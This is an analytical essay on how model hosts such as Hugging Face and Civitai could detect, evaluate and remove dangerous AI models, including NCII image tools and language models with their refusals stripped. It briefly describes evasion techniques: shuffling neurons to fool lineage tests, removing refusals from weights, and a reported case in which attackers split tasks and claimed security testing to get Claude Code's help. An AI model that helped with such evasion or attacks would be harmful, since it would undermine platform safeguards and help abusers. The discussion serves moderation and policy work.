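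Hash matching fails when a file changes at all, because any change gives a completely different hash. An uploader can alter the last digit of one weight among billions, and the model will behave exactly as before but no longer match. The hash often changes without any attempt at evasion. Hobbyists routinely publish a popular model in a dozen compressed sizes, each with its own hash, so a ban on the original file would leave all of them up. Hosts that search for known images of child abuse handle the same problem with looser fingerprints, which still match after an image is resized. For models, the nearest equivalent is a test of whether one model descends from another.

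### Descendants of known models

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model that theirs was derived from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found more than 60% of models on the site list no parent. It presents a tool that works out the parent from the model's weights.

The method relies on the way training works. It starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning then moves the weights only slightly. The tool reads samples from the same positions in both models and measures how closely they line up:

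similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of sampled weights, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A score near 1 indicates a common origin, and a score near 0 indicates none. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other measures. It takes about two minutes for a model of that size because it reads only a small part of the file.

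An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this particular score. The neurons within a layer can stand in any order as long as the connections on both sides move with them, so a short program can shuffle them all without changing the model's answers. The positions then no longer match. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around the trick by multiplying the weights that lead into a group of neurons (A) by the weights that lead out of it (B). If P is the shuffle and Pᵀ its reverse, then

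(B Pᵀ)(P A) = B A

The reverse shuffle cancels the shuffle, so the product doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Thakur and Khoury compare these products after subtracting a component that all trained models of this type share. When they shuffled fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, the simple similarity score fell by more than 93%, while theirs barely changed.

A third approach needs no access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends two models the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next word. The test then checks whether the suspect model matches its supposed parent significantly more often than it matches unrelated models. This could help against a service that runs a banned model under another name, but somebody has to run every model in the comparison,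 which takes more computation than reading a file.

| Test | Tried on | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nikolić and colleagues, from answers | More than 600 models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer | 5–10% of the matches it reported were wrong, and it missed 10–20% of true descendants |
| Bin Adil and Aamir, from weights | 13 true descendants and 107 unrelated pairs | None |
| Thakur and Khoury, from weights | 97 pairs of small models, and 10 public models compared with Llama 2 | None |

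The perfect scores come from small tests. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 107 of them. At that rate, it would produce tens of thousands of false matches across Hugging Face. Bin Adil and Aamir themselves interpret their result as no errors at this scale. They also left two awkward cases out of the scoring, and the tool did not identify descent in either. It found no match for one of them, a model whose makers had enlarged it from 32 layers to 48.

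Deliberate evasion is also easier than it appears from the table. In one of Thakur and Khoury's experiments on small models, an attacker could lower a descendant's score to the detection threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, though getting reliably below it took a 12% loss. No test based on weights can detect distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, because the new model picks up much of the skill but none of the weights.

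Casper and colleagues list several other unsolved problems. Mapping the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods they reviewed could not handle models merged from several parents or detect relationships between models of different designs. Merged models have since become easier to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated proportions of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29 for a published merge of three models whose actual proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They had to supply a list of possible parents, which a platform checking for banned models would have.

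A platform can compare each upload with a short list of dangerous models without tracing every model's ancestry. At two minutes per model, checking the roughly 2,500 models uploaded to Hugging Face each day would take about 83 hours of computing, which four ordinary machines could handle. Checking a backlog of 2.9 million models would take 100 machines about 40 days. Large models would take longer, and many repositories hold several versions, but the cost is modest for a company of Hugging Face's size.

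The larger difficulty is that a model's ancestry is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. An abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 descends from GLM-5.3, but so does every harmless fine-tuned version, and Thakur and Khoury's score doesn't even show which of two related models is the parent. A lineage test is therefore most useful when the platform objects to the ancestor itself, for example a model trained specifically for ransomware. To pick out the abliterated copies, the platform would have to compare what each uploader changed. Bin Adil and Aamir's method for merges does subtract the shared original and compare the changes, though they did not try it for this purpose.

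### Dangerous capabilities

Someone has to run a model to learn what it can do. The file of weights has no labels marking knowledge of hacking or viruses, and each skill is spread across millions of numbers that also serve other purposes. Two models of the same size and design can have completely different abilities. A model's size and parent model give a rough idea of how capable it could be.

To test one uploaded model, a platform would have to run it on a computer with enough memory, set it realistic tasks and grade the results. Hacking tests need a closed network of practice machines for the model to attack. Biology tests rely mostly on questions written by experts, because having a model guide the making of a real pathogen would be too dangerous. Good answers to those questions don't prove that a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

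The tester also has to get past refusals. A model that declines every request looks harmless, but a user can remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues therefore want evaluations that include tampering, in which the tester fine-tunes the model toward the harmful task before measuring it. They note that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But the result varies with the training data and settings, and trying every combination would take far too much computing. Of the prominent open-weight models whose documentation they reviewed, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report of such tests.

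Even a careful test measures a model in only one setting. Casper and colleagues describe a model with filtered training data that could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. A platform that certified this model as lacking such knowledge would have been correct, but a user with a search tool could still have used it to get the answers.

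Testing every model on a site with 2.9 million models would cost $2.9 million even at a dollar per model. Thorough hacking tests seem expensive, since Epoch AI's researchers spent roughly $1,000 on each working attack they got from GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues also list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, and they suggest combining evaluation with tests of descent. That would save a lot of money, because abliteration leaves a model's skills largely unchanged. A platform could test GLM-5.3 once, with its refusals removed, and apply the result to its compressed and abliterated copies. It would need new tests only for versions that someone had trained on specialist material.

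When a model scores high on a test of dangerous skills, the platform still has to weigh who would use it. Defenders use the same hacking skills as criminals. In biology, a model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies can help vaccine designers choose a strain, but it could also help someone trying to make a virus worse. Biology may be the easier case, because restricting access can work for a specialist model with few users.

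Platforms rarely need such tests for sexual deepfakes, because an adapter's sample pictures usually show who it imitates, and a general image editor can obviously alter photographs of people.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose someone built an automatic classifier for dangerous models anyway. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. For illustration, assume that 0.1% of them, or 2,900, are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

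- Dangerous models caught: 2,900 × 0.95 = 2,755
- Harmless models flagged: 2,897,100 × 0.02 = 57,942
- All flagged models: 60,697
- Share of flagged models that are dangerous: 2,755 / 60,697 = 4.5%

The classifier labels about 98% of models correctly, but about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces many more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless models.

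Checking fewer models is the obvious remedy. The popular group in the table is the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues found accounted for about half of all downloads. The trending group is a hypothetical list of 2,000 new models that are quickly gaining users.

| Models checked | Share assumed dangerous | Flagged | Dangerous among them | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
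| All 2.9 million | 0.1% | 60,697 | 2,755 | 4.5% |
| 2,875 popular | 0.1% | 60 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 2,875 popular | 1% | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 2,000 newly trending | 5% | 133 | 95 | 71% |

Checking fewer models greatly reduces the work, since one person could review 60 in a week or two. But as the second row shows, the alarms become more reliable only if dangerous models are more common in the smaller group. They may be more common among new models that spread because they are both strong and unrestricted, and rarer among the most popular models, since large companies publish many of those. A platform could also start with the roughly 6,500 models that, as Stokel-Walker reported, carried labels such as "abliterated", where the share of dangerous models is presumably higher than 0.1%.

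In the third row, the classifier catches 27 dangerous models, while more than 2,800 others outside the group go unchecked. Missing those models may be acceptable for hacking, where the few strongest model families matter most, but not for adapters that imitate private people, which can do harm with very few downloads.

A platform can also keep the work manageable by checking models as they are uploaded. With 2,500 uploads a day and the same assumed rates, the classifier would flag about 52, two or three of them correctly. Two reviewers could check all of these, spending 15 minutes on each. That is enough time to look at an adapter's sample pictures, but not to find out how well a language model can hack.

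A second check on the flagged models helps more than narrowing does. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the 60,697 alarms would shrink to about 3,776, and 69% of those would be correct. Real checks would do worse, because both are likely to flag the same legitimate security tools.

Malware scanning already produces large numbers of alarms. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Its scanner flags any code that could run, whatever the author's intent, so many of these models are probably harmless. False alarms are tolerable here because an alarm only puts a notice beside the file. If a platform automatically removed every model that the imaginary classifier flagged, it would take down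 almost 58,000 harmless models to stop 2,755 dangerous ones.

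## Does removing a model keep it out of reach?

When a repository removes a model, the download link stops working, but people who already have the file keep it and can upload it somewhere else. The effect of the removal depends on whether anyone does so and how hard others will look for the new copy. Civitai's deletion of its models of real people in May 2025 was a test of this.

### Civitai's ban

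Before the ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found that 33,804, about 15%, were adapters made to imitate a real person. The site encouraged such adapters with a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, described how users got around the site's rule against sexual pictures of real people by combining an adapter for a person with one for a sex act and posting the results elsewhere.

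Civitai banned the adapters under pressure from its card payment processor, after years of press coverage had not led it to do so. On April 23, 2025, the site banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The processor still dropped Civitai. Civitai's chief executive told LA Weekly that the processor did not want to support platforms that allow AI-generated explicit content, and that Civitai would find a processor specializing in high-risk businesses rather than give that content up. Card payments stopped on May 23, so users could no longer start a membership or buy the site's currency for generating images, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

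The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, clothed or not. The ban also covered film characters drawn to look like the actors who played them. Civitai mentioned new American and European laws, but it said the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It had apparently given up the models of real people to keep the rest of its explicit content, but in July it still had no payment processor.

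Volunteers had started saving the models earlier in May, as soon as Civitai said that its processor was pressing it to change its rules. They organized on Discord, where their group grew from about a hundred members in late May to several hundred by July. They also shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than they expected. One volunteer told Maiberg that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", and a prolific maker of non-consensual pornography complained on Telegram about losing them.

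In July 2025 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had deleted on Hugging Face. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had scraped Civitai for their research, had given the reporter a list of all the deleted models, at least 50,000 in total. So about one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. That is a minimum, because some copies probably escaped the search and others were on different sites. The other nine in ten may also matter less than they seem to, because volunteers in a hurry presumably saved the popular models first.

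The copies on Hugging Face had bland names and did not show whom they imitated, so searching the site for a celebrity would not find them. The volunteers built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the copy. Removal delayed people who knew about that website by perhaps a minute, while people who knew only Civitai found nothing.

The lookup website also accepted a model's hash, which implies that many copies were identical to the originals. Hugging Face could have caught those by comparing new uploads with the hashes on the researchers' list, which Civitai also had. Policy was the bigger obstacle, since Hugging Face's rules do not explicitly forbid models that imitate real people, and a hash list only helps a site that wants to remove the models on it.

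Many other Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a feature for importing models from Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art also restricted sexual models and models of celebrities and switched off the import feature, citing requirements from credit card organizations, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). The card companies could put pressure on both sites because both sold things, but they would not have that leverage over an archive that charged nothing.

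### Copies across eight sites

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured copying on a larger scale. They searched eight sites that host or index text-to-image models, including Civitai, Hugging Face and ModelScope, for models published between October 2022 and May 2026. They counted a model as harmful if its description advertised something that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. A list of 99 search terms produced 42,906 candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5 read their descriptions and kept 23,947. Two experts checked a sample of 500 of these decisions and found that about 12% of the "harmful" labels were wrong.

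The definition is broad. Three-quarters of the 23,947 models were advertised as producing sexual content of some kind, much of it mild enough that most of the sites allow it, and 38% as able to draw characters owned by someone else. Only 935 imitated real people, probably in part because Civitai had already deleted such models from its site. The search could find only openly advertised models, and it left out language models, video models and models that only edit pictures. It counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. The results are therefore better evidence about how image models spread in general than about NCII in particular.

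Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models they found (9,760) were mirrored, meaning that the hosting site labeled them as copies from elsewhere. Of these, 8,318 were on a single archive site, which people set up to preserve models that Civitai and other sites remove. All of the archive's models come from other sites, so they all count as mirrored. On the other seven sites, about 9% of models were mirrored.

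Their other headline figure, 11.99%, is the share of the archive's 8,318 models that had disappeared from Civitai under a ban but were still available through the archive. Those 997 models make up about 4% of the whole sample. Calculating the odds that a banned model survives would require knowing how many models Civitai banned in total, and a search of live sites can't find the models that vanished everywhere. The nearest thing to a survival rate is still the one in ten that 404 Media found on Hugging Face.

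The archive grew suddenly after Civitai's first rule change. It received 62% of all the models in the sample dated April 2025, and four-fifths of those arrived on April 24, the day after the new rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules may have influenced which platform developers chose. A jump on one day looks more like a bulk import by archivists, especially as developers did not leave Civitai, which gained 451 new models that fitted the definition in April and 446 in May.

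People who make NCII do use archives of this kind. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a 4chan board where users request and share AI-made sexual images of real people. They counted 24,105 such images and videos. The posts and the guides they linked to led to 1,451 sexual models, 98.7% of them on one archive site, which the researchers did not name to avoid sending it visitors. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but people could still download them. Here too the sample leaves out models that were no longer available, because the researchers counted only links that worked. But this community evidently relies heavily on models that a repository has already deleted.

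### A few accounts on one host

The archive that Wang and colleagues studied stores few of the files itself. It shows a description and sample pictures for each model and links to files on other sites, mainly Hugging Face. The researchers followed the links from 2,099 of its models and found 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts.

Hugging Face could therefore do a lot of damage to the archive with little work. The archive publishes the links, so staff would not have to search for the repositories. At 15 minutes each, one person could review all 942 in about six working weeks. However, the company relies mostly on complaints, and visitors see little on these repositories' pages to complain about. About 80% had no description or an empty one, and only 12% had the label that warns of adult content.

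The same concentration also helps the archivists. A few hundred committed people can preserve models for everyone else, so banned models can return even if the ban angers few people. Two of the repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files, so deleting one would have left every file available in the other. Only 365 of those files were models in the researchers' sample. Deleting both repositories would remove thousands of files that nobody had examined, while deleting only the 365 would require Hugging Face to identify each one.

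Archivists could fairly easily replace Hugging Face with a hobby site for adapters, but probably not for the largest language models. If each adapter takes up 200 megabytes, a generous figure for many of them, all 5,000 models that reappeared in July 2025 would fit into one terabyte, and a volunteer could keep them on an ordinary hard drive. A single copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second would take about 31 hours, and the new host would have to pay for every later download.

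Language models with their safeguards removed spread in a similar way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) examined uploads to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 and found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies for home computers, or 2.4 copies per original. The originals came from scattered makers, 61% of whom published only one model, but three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies. One maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the other originals averaged about two. Taking down a popular original therefore leaves the most copies behind.

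10a Labs concludes that removing originals hardly reduces supply, and that changes at the few accounts that do the copying would have a larger effect. This seems right as far as it goes, though the counts come from a single pass by GPT-5 that nobody checked against human judgment. One of the three large accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, along with its 936 copies of stripped models. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models persist elsewhere, but it did not count those copies or the people who stopped using the models. About three-quarters of that account's models were stripped ones. Another of the three has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of them stripped, and closing it would mostly hurt people who want ordinary models in a convenient format.

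### How fast is fast enough?

How many people get a model before its removal depends on how quickly the host responds. Much the same applies to malware, as an extreme case showed in May 2026. Someone uploaded a repository to Hugging Face that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed its instructions ran a file that, on Windows, installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it.

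The download figure comes from HiddenLayer, the security firm that discovered the malware. Its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. If real people made up the same share of downloads as of likes, about 1.5%, there were about 3,700 real downloads. That is only a guess, because real users often download without leaving a like.

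Assuming a steady rate, the exposure is

downloads by real people = r × s × T

where r is the number of downloads per hour (244,000 / 18, or about 13,600), s is the share made by real people, and T is the number of hours before removal.

| Time to removal | If all downloads were real | If 10% were | If 1.5% were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 13,600 | 1,360 | 200 |
| 6 hours | 81,300 | 8,130 | 1,220 |
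| 18 hours | 244,000 | 24,400 | 3,660 |
| 48 hours | 650,700 | 65,100 | 9,760 |

The right-hand column is probably the most accurate, though even there, most people who downloaded the files may not have run them on Windows. The download rate probably wasn't steady either, because a repository gains downloads faster as it climbs the trending list. If the hourly rate grew in proportion to time, removal after six hours would leave a ninth of the 18-hour total rather than the third shown in the table, so a quick response would prevent more downloads than the table suggests.

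The last row is realistic. When *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reported a model on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, Hugging Face removed it within two days. It acted the same day in the November 2026 case of the AI agent that published malware. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same malicious code, which another account had uploaded on April 24, almost two weeks before the firm's warning.

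Removal stops malware from claiming new victims, because each victim has to download it. A model that someone wants to misuse is different, since its users keep it and any of them can publish it again. Suppose that each person who downloads a model has a small chance q of re-uploading it, independently of the others. After N downloads, the chance that at least one person does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

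With q at one in a thousand, P is about 10% after 100 downloads, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. Nobody has measured q, and archivists with batch software act faster than the formula assumes. Still, it shows why removing a model early can succeed completely, while removing a popular model late almost never does. Cui and colleagues conclude that repositories should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deletion afterwards comes too late. To do that, a platform must recognize a harmful model when it is uploaded, which is feasible for an adapter whose sample pictures reveal its purpose but mostly isn't for a language model.

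### Who gives up and who moves

None of these studies measured whether people made fewer abusive images, or attacked fewer computers, after a removal. There is related evidence from online black markets, which sell drugs, weapons and stolen card numbers. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened after 24 of these markets closed, some because police raided them and others because their operators ran off with the money. Customers pay in Bitcoin, which leaves a public record, so the researchers could follow 133 million transactions among 38 million users between 2011 and 2019.

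Total trade across all the markets fell after each closure, then recovered within nine days on average and within three days in half the cases. Five days after a closure, about 85% of the regular users the researchers would have expected to see on the closed market were trading on another one. On average, two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the largest one left.

The people who did not move were much smaller traders. The median user who moved had traded $3,883, compared with $387 for users who did not. ElBahrawy and colleagues conclude that closures mainly affect people who were not very active. As a rough illustration, suppose 15% of users give up and each of them does a tenth as much as those who stay. The closure then removes 15% of the users but only about 2% of the activity:

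0.15 × 1 / (0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 10) = 1.7%

Whether this counts as success depends on who causes the harm. A boy who makes one fake nude of a classmate hurts her as much as an experienced producer would, so losing 15% of such users prevents close to 15% of that harm. In hacking, a few skilled groups do most of the damage, so the 2% figure matters more.

Customers of a black market for drugs have to find a new seller each time they want to buy, whereas someone who has downloaded an AI model never needs to return. But drug buyers are already committed enough to install special software and pay in cryptocurrency. Many people who download an adapter are less committed, so a larger share of them may give up when it is removed.

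Convenience seems to affect which stripped language models software developers choose. 10a Labs found 1,643 public programs on GitHub that use or recommend such models. Of these, 43% mention Ollama, a tool that fetches a model from its own library with one command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models that Ollama offers by default powers 30% of the programs. The number of new programs rose sharply in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and before the surge in stripped models that began that November. Most developers seem to take whatever is easiest to install, so dropping a model from a popular library would probably deter more of them than deleting one of many copies on Hugging Face.

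But casual users don't always have to find a model themselves. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, many people post a photograph and ask for a fake, and others who have the models and hardware make it for them, usually for free. The most active creator produced 780 items in the 41 days. As long as a few such people have the models, a user who could never install one can still get a fake, which weakens the argument that small obstacles protect victims by deterring unskilled users.

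Abusers can also switch methods. Non-celebrities made up 56% of the targets on the board, and requests for them outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. Most of the shared adapters imitating a person depicted famous women, whose photographs are easy to collect. To target anyone else, producers can use general models that edit a single picture or turn it into a short video. Civitai's ban on models of real people therefore mainly helps celebrities and internet personalities. To protect a private person, a platform would have to act against general image editors, which have many legitimate users.

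For cyberattacks, removing a model has even less effect on determined users. If a repository takes down a version of GLM-5.3 that has had its refusals removed, an attacker who owns or can rent the hardware can download the ordinary version and remove the refusals again with one command. Takedowns would make a lasting difference only if repositories also dropped the original before many people had copied it.

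A specialist biological model is a better candidate for removal because it has few users, and most of them are scientists who have no wish to republish it. If one in a thousand downloads led to a re-upload, a repository that removed the model within its first hundred downloads would have about a 90% chance of removing the only public copy.

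## Can companies that run models do more than those that only store them?

A company that runs a model handles every request its customers make, so it can filter requests, ban a customer or switch the model off for all of them at once, whereas a repository can only stop new downloads.

How much of this power a company has depends on what it sells.

| Service | Does it see requests and answers? | Does it know who is asking? | What can someone do after being cut off? |
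| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's own service for a closed model | Yes | It knows the account holder, who may be a company with users of its own | Use a different model |
| An independent host of open-weight models | Yes, though it may keep no record | It knows the account holder, as above | Move to another host of the same model |
| A routing service, which forwards each request to one of many hosts | Yes | It knows its own customer, but the host behind it may see only the router | Go to a host directly |
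| A cloud company that rents out whole machines | Normally not; it sees the rental, the running time and the traffic | Yes, from the account and payment | Rent elsewhere |
| Hugging Face, for a Space on its free graphics cards | It could | It knows the Space's author, but often not the visitor | Try another Space |

The developer of a closed model can do the most to stop misuse because nobody else has the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims. A company that had only published the weights would have seen none of this. But the attackers broke into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. They had got the model to help by splitting the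 work into small tasks that looked innocent and telling it that they were doing legitimate security testing.

Independent hosts can act just as quickly, but their customers can switch to another provider. In 2023 the inference provider OctoML was generating images for Civitai's users. According to internal OctoML messages and other material obtained by 404 Media, some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML added a filter against sexually explicit images and then ended the relationship. Civitai meanwhile began blocking nude images of certain celebrities and automatically altering requests for mature content to keep children out of the images. OctoML's pressure coincided with these safeguards but did not end image generation on Civitai, which was still selling it in 2025.

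A company that runs a model can also withdraw it from a single country. A British company ran three "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and Australians made about 100,000 visits a month to them. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gave the company an official warning for letting people use the services to make child sexual exploitation material. The company then blocked Australian users, but people elsewhere could still use the services. An Australian could probably get around the block by disguising their location, though a schoolchild looking for the easiest option may not bother.

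### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

The most detailed evidence about what a host does with these powers comes from Hugging Face's Spaces, which people can often use free and without an account. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published three tests of Spaces in July 2026.

For the first, it collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative task on June 25. It then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the code of those that produce images or video for filters. Only 3% of the audited Spaces checked their output, and none checked the visitor's text or picture. Most of the filters came with the image model Stable Diffusion, and these return an error message if the finished picture is explicit.

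These figures cover only the code in the Spaces. They would not include a filter inside the model or at an outside company that a Space calls. Hugging Face could remove Spaces after complaints even if no author had installed a filter, so The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* is wrong to treat 3% as the rate at which the company enforces its policy.

In the second test, AI Forensics checked whether the missing filters matter. It gave each of the nine models behind Hugging Face's highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain instruction to undress them. Seven complied. Because the request was undisguised, the result probably shows what an unskilled visitor would get from the leading tools, but nine models are weak evidence about the rest.

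For the third test, AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which did not advertise adult content. The Spaces recorded visitors' requests and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of the classifications by hand.

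| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualize the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualize someone. Recognizable public figures were the subject of 3.6% of all requests, a far smaller share than Cui and colleagues found on 4chan.

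The number of minors is the least certain figure, because Gemma had to judge age from a photograph or a few words and AI Forensics did not publish Gemma's error rate. In a later note, two of the organization's researchers put the share at up to 4.5% of all requests, slightly below the 4.9% calculated from the table. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictured people were real, because some visitors may have uploaded AI-generated faces.

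AI Forensics calls 73% a lower bound, because it had not marketed its Spaces for sexual use. But the figure may be too high, at least as a measure of image editing in general. Mainstream services such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse sexual requests, so people who want such images have to look elsewhere, while people who want a background removed do not. Visitors who got the error message may also have reworded their requests several times, and each version would have been counted. Even if half the sexual requests were repeats, removing them would still leave sexual requests as more than half of the total.

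### What Hugging Face said

Within days, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's portal for reporting illegal content and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on July 30 that the Commission said it was examining the findings.

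On the same day, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Clément Delangue. She wrote that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged to the press a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on it. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

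Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had tried either measure and exactly what had prevented it. She also wanted to know:

- how the company reviewed a Space before the public could use it
- how many Spaces it had identified as able to make NCII, and how many it had removed
- which safeguards were the responsibility of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service
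- how a person shown in such an image could notify the company

She set a deadline of August 20, 2026. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published an answer.

The Next Web sets out the best argument on Hugging Face's side. A repository does not build these tools or sell them for this purpose, and a rule that made it responsible for its users' behavior would also apply to GitHub and every cloud provider. On this view, safeguards belong in the model and in the law. The argument is persuasive for files that Hugging Face only stores, but weaker for Spaces, because there the company supplies the graphics card that generates the image, often at its own expense and for a visitor it cannot identify.

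### Could Hugging Face filter its Spaces?

Whether filtering is possible depends on how a Space works. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* lists three types. A static Space is a web page, and any computing happens in the visitor's browser or on someone else's server. In a Docker Space, the creator packages their own software and decides what form requests take. A Gradio Space uses a toolkit of standard page parts, such as a text box for the prompt and a gallery for the pictures.

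Hugging Face has a natural place to put a filter in Gradio Spaces that use its free graphics cards, a scheme called ZeroGPU. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* explains how it works:

1. The author marks the function that needs a graphics card.
2. When a visitor presses the button, Hugging Face's system assigns a card to that function.
3. The function runs. In the company's example it takes the visitor's prompt and returns finished images.
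4. Hugging Face takes the card back and deducts the time from the visitor's daily allowance.

The company's own code therefore surrounds the step that turns a prompt into a picture. The company already limits use there, allowing two minutes of computing a day for people who haven't signed in, five for free accounts and forty for paying ones. If an edit takes ten seconds, an anonymous visitor can make twelve a day.

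A developer could evade such a filter by scrambling the prompt before it reached the marked function and unscrambling it inside. Most developers of general image editors probably don't want to do this. They just didn't add a filter, so a default one would cover their apps.

Hugging Face could also test Spaces in advance, without reading users' requests. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces as API endpoints*, other programs can call any Gradio Space automatically and get a list of the inputs it accepts. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, built a system that tests Spaces this way. It gives an image editor a photograph, then checks whether the face in the result still matches the original and whether the picture is now sexual. Both checks use free software. A Space whose results meet both conditions can undress the person in a photograph.

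They found that about 46 (83%) of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending on the site used Gradio, and their system found several Spaces that could undress people. They did not publish an error rate or say how many Spaces they tested. They concede that the result depends on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, that a nudity detector misses images that put clothed people in sexual poses, and that the method cannot test for celebrity fakes made from text alone.

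| Possible safeguard | Who could apply it | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking prompts and pictures as a ZeroGPU function runs | Hugging Face | Authors who disguise the data, and Spaces on other hardware |
| Sending test photographs to Gradio Spaces | Hugging Face | Docker and static Spaces, and tools that work only from text |
| Filtering inside a Docker Space | The author, in most cases | Any author who doesn't want a filter |
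| Filtering on an outside server that a Space calls | The outside company | Any company that doesn't want a filter |

Hugging Face is therefore right that it can't filter every Space, but it could cover most of the popular image editors. It could also repeat the test each time it rebuilds a Space after a code change, so that an author couldn't pass once and add the undressing function later.

False alarms would be a much smaller problem than when a platform searches millions of models for a few dangerous ones. In AI Forensics' sample about 61% of requests sought to undress or sexualize the person pictured (0.73 × 0.83). Suppose a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 requests:

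- Abusive requests blocked: 606 × 0.95 = 576
- Other requests blocked: 394 × 0.02 = 8
- Share of blocks that are right: 576 / 584 = 98.6%

The same error rates gave 4.5% for a scan of every model on the site. The real figure would be lower than 98.6%, because a filter cannot determine whether the person exists or has agreed. But a user loses little when a provider wrongly refuses to undress an AI-generated person, while deleting a developer's model by mistake can destroy useful work.

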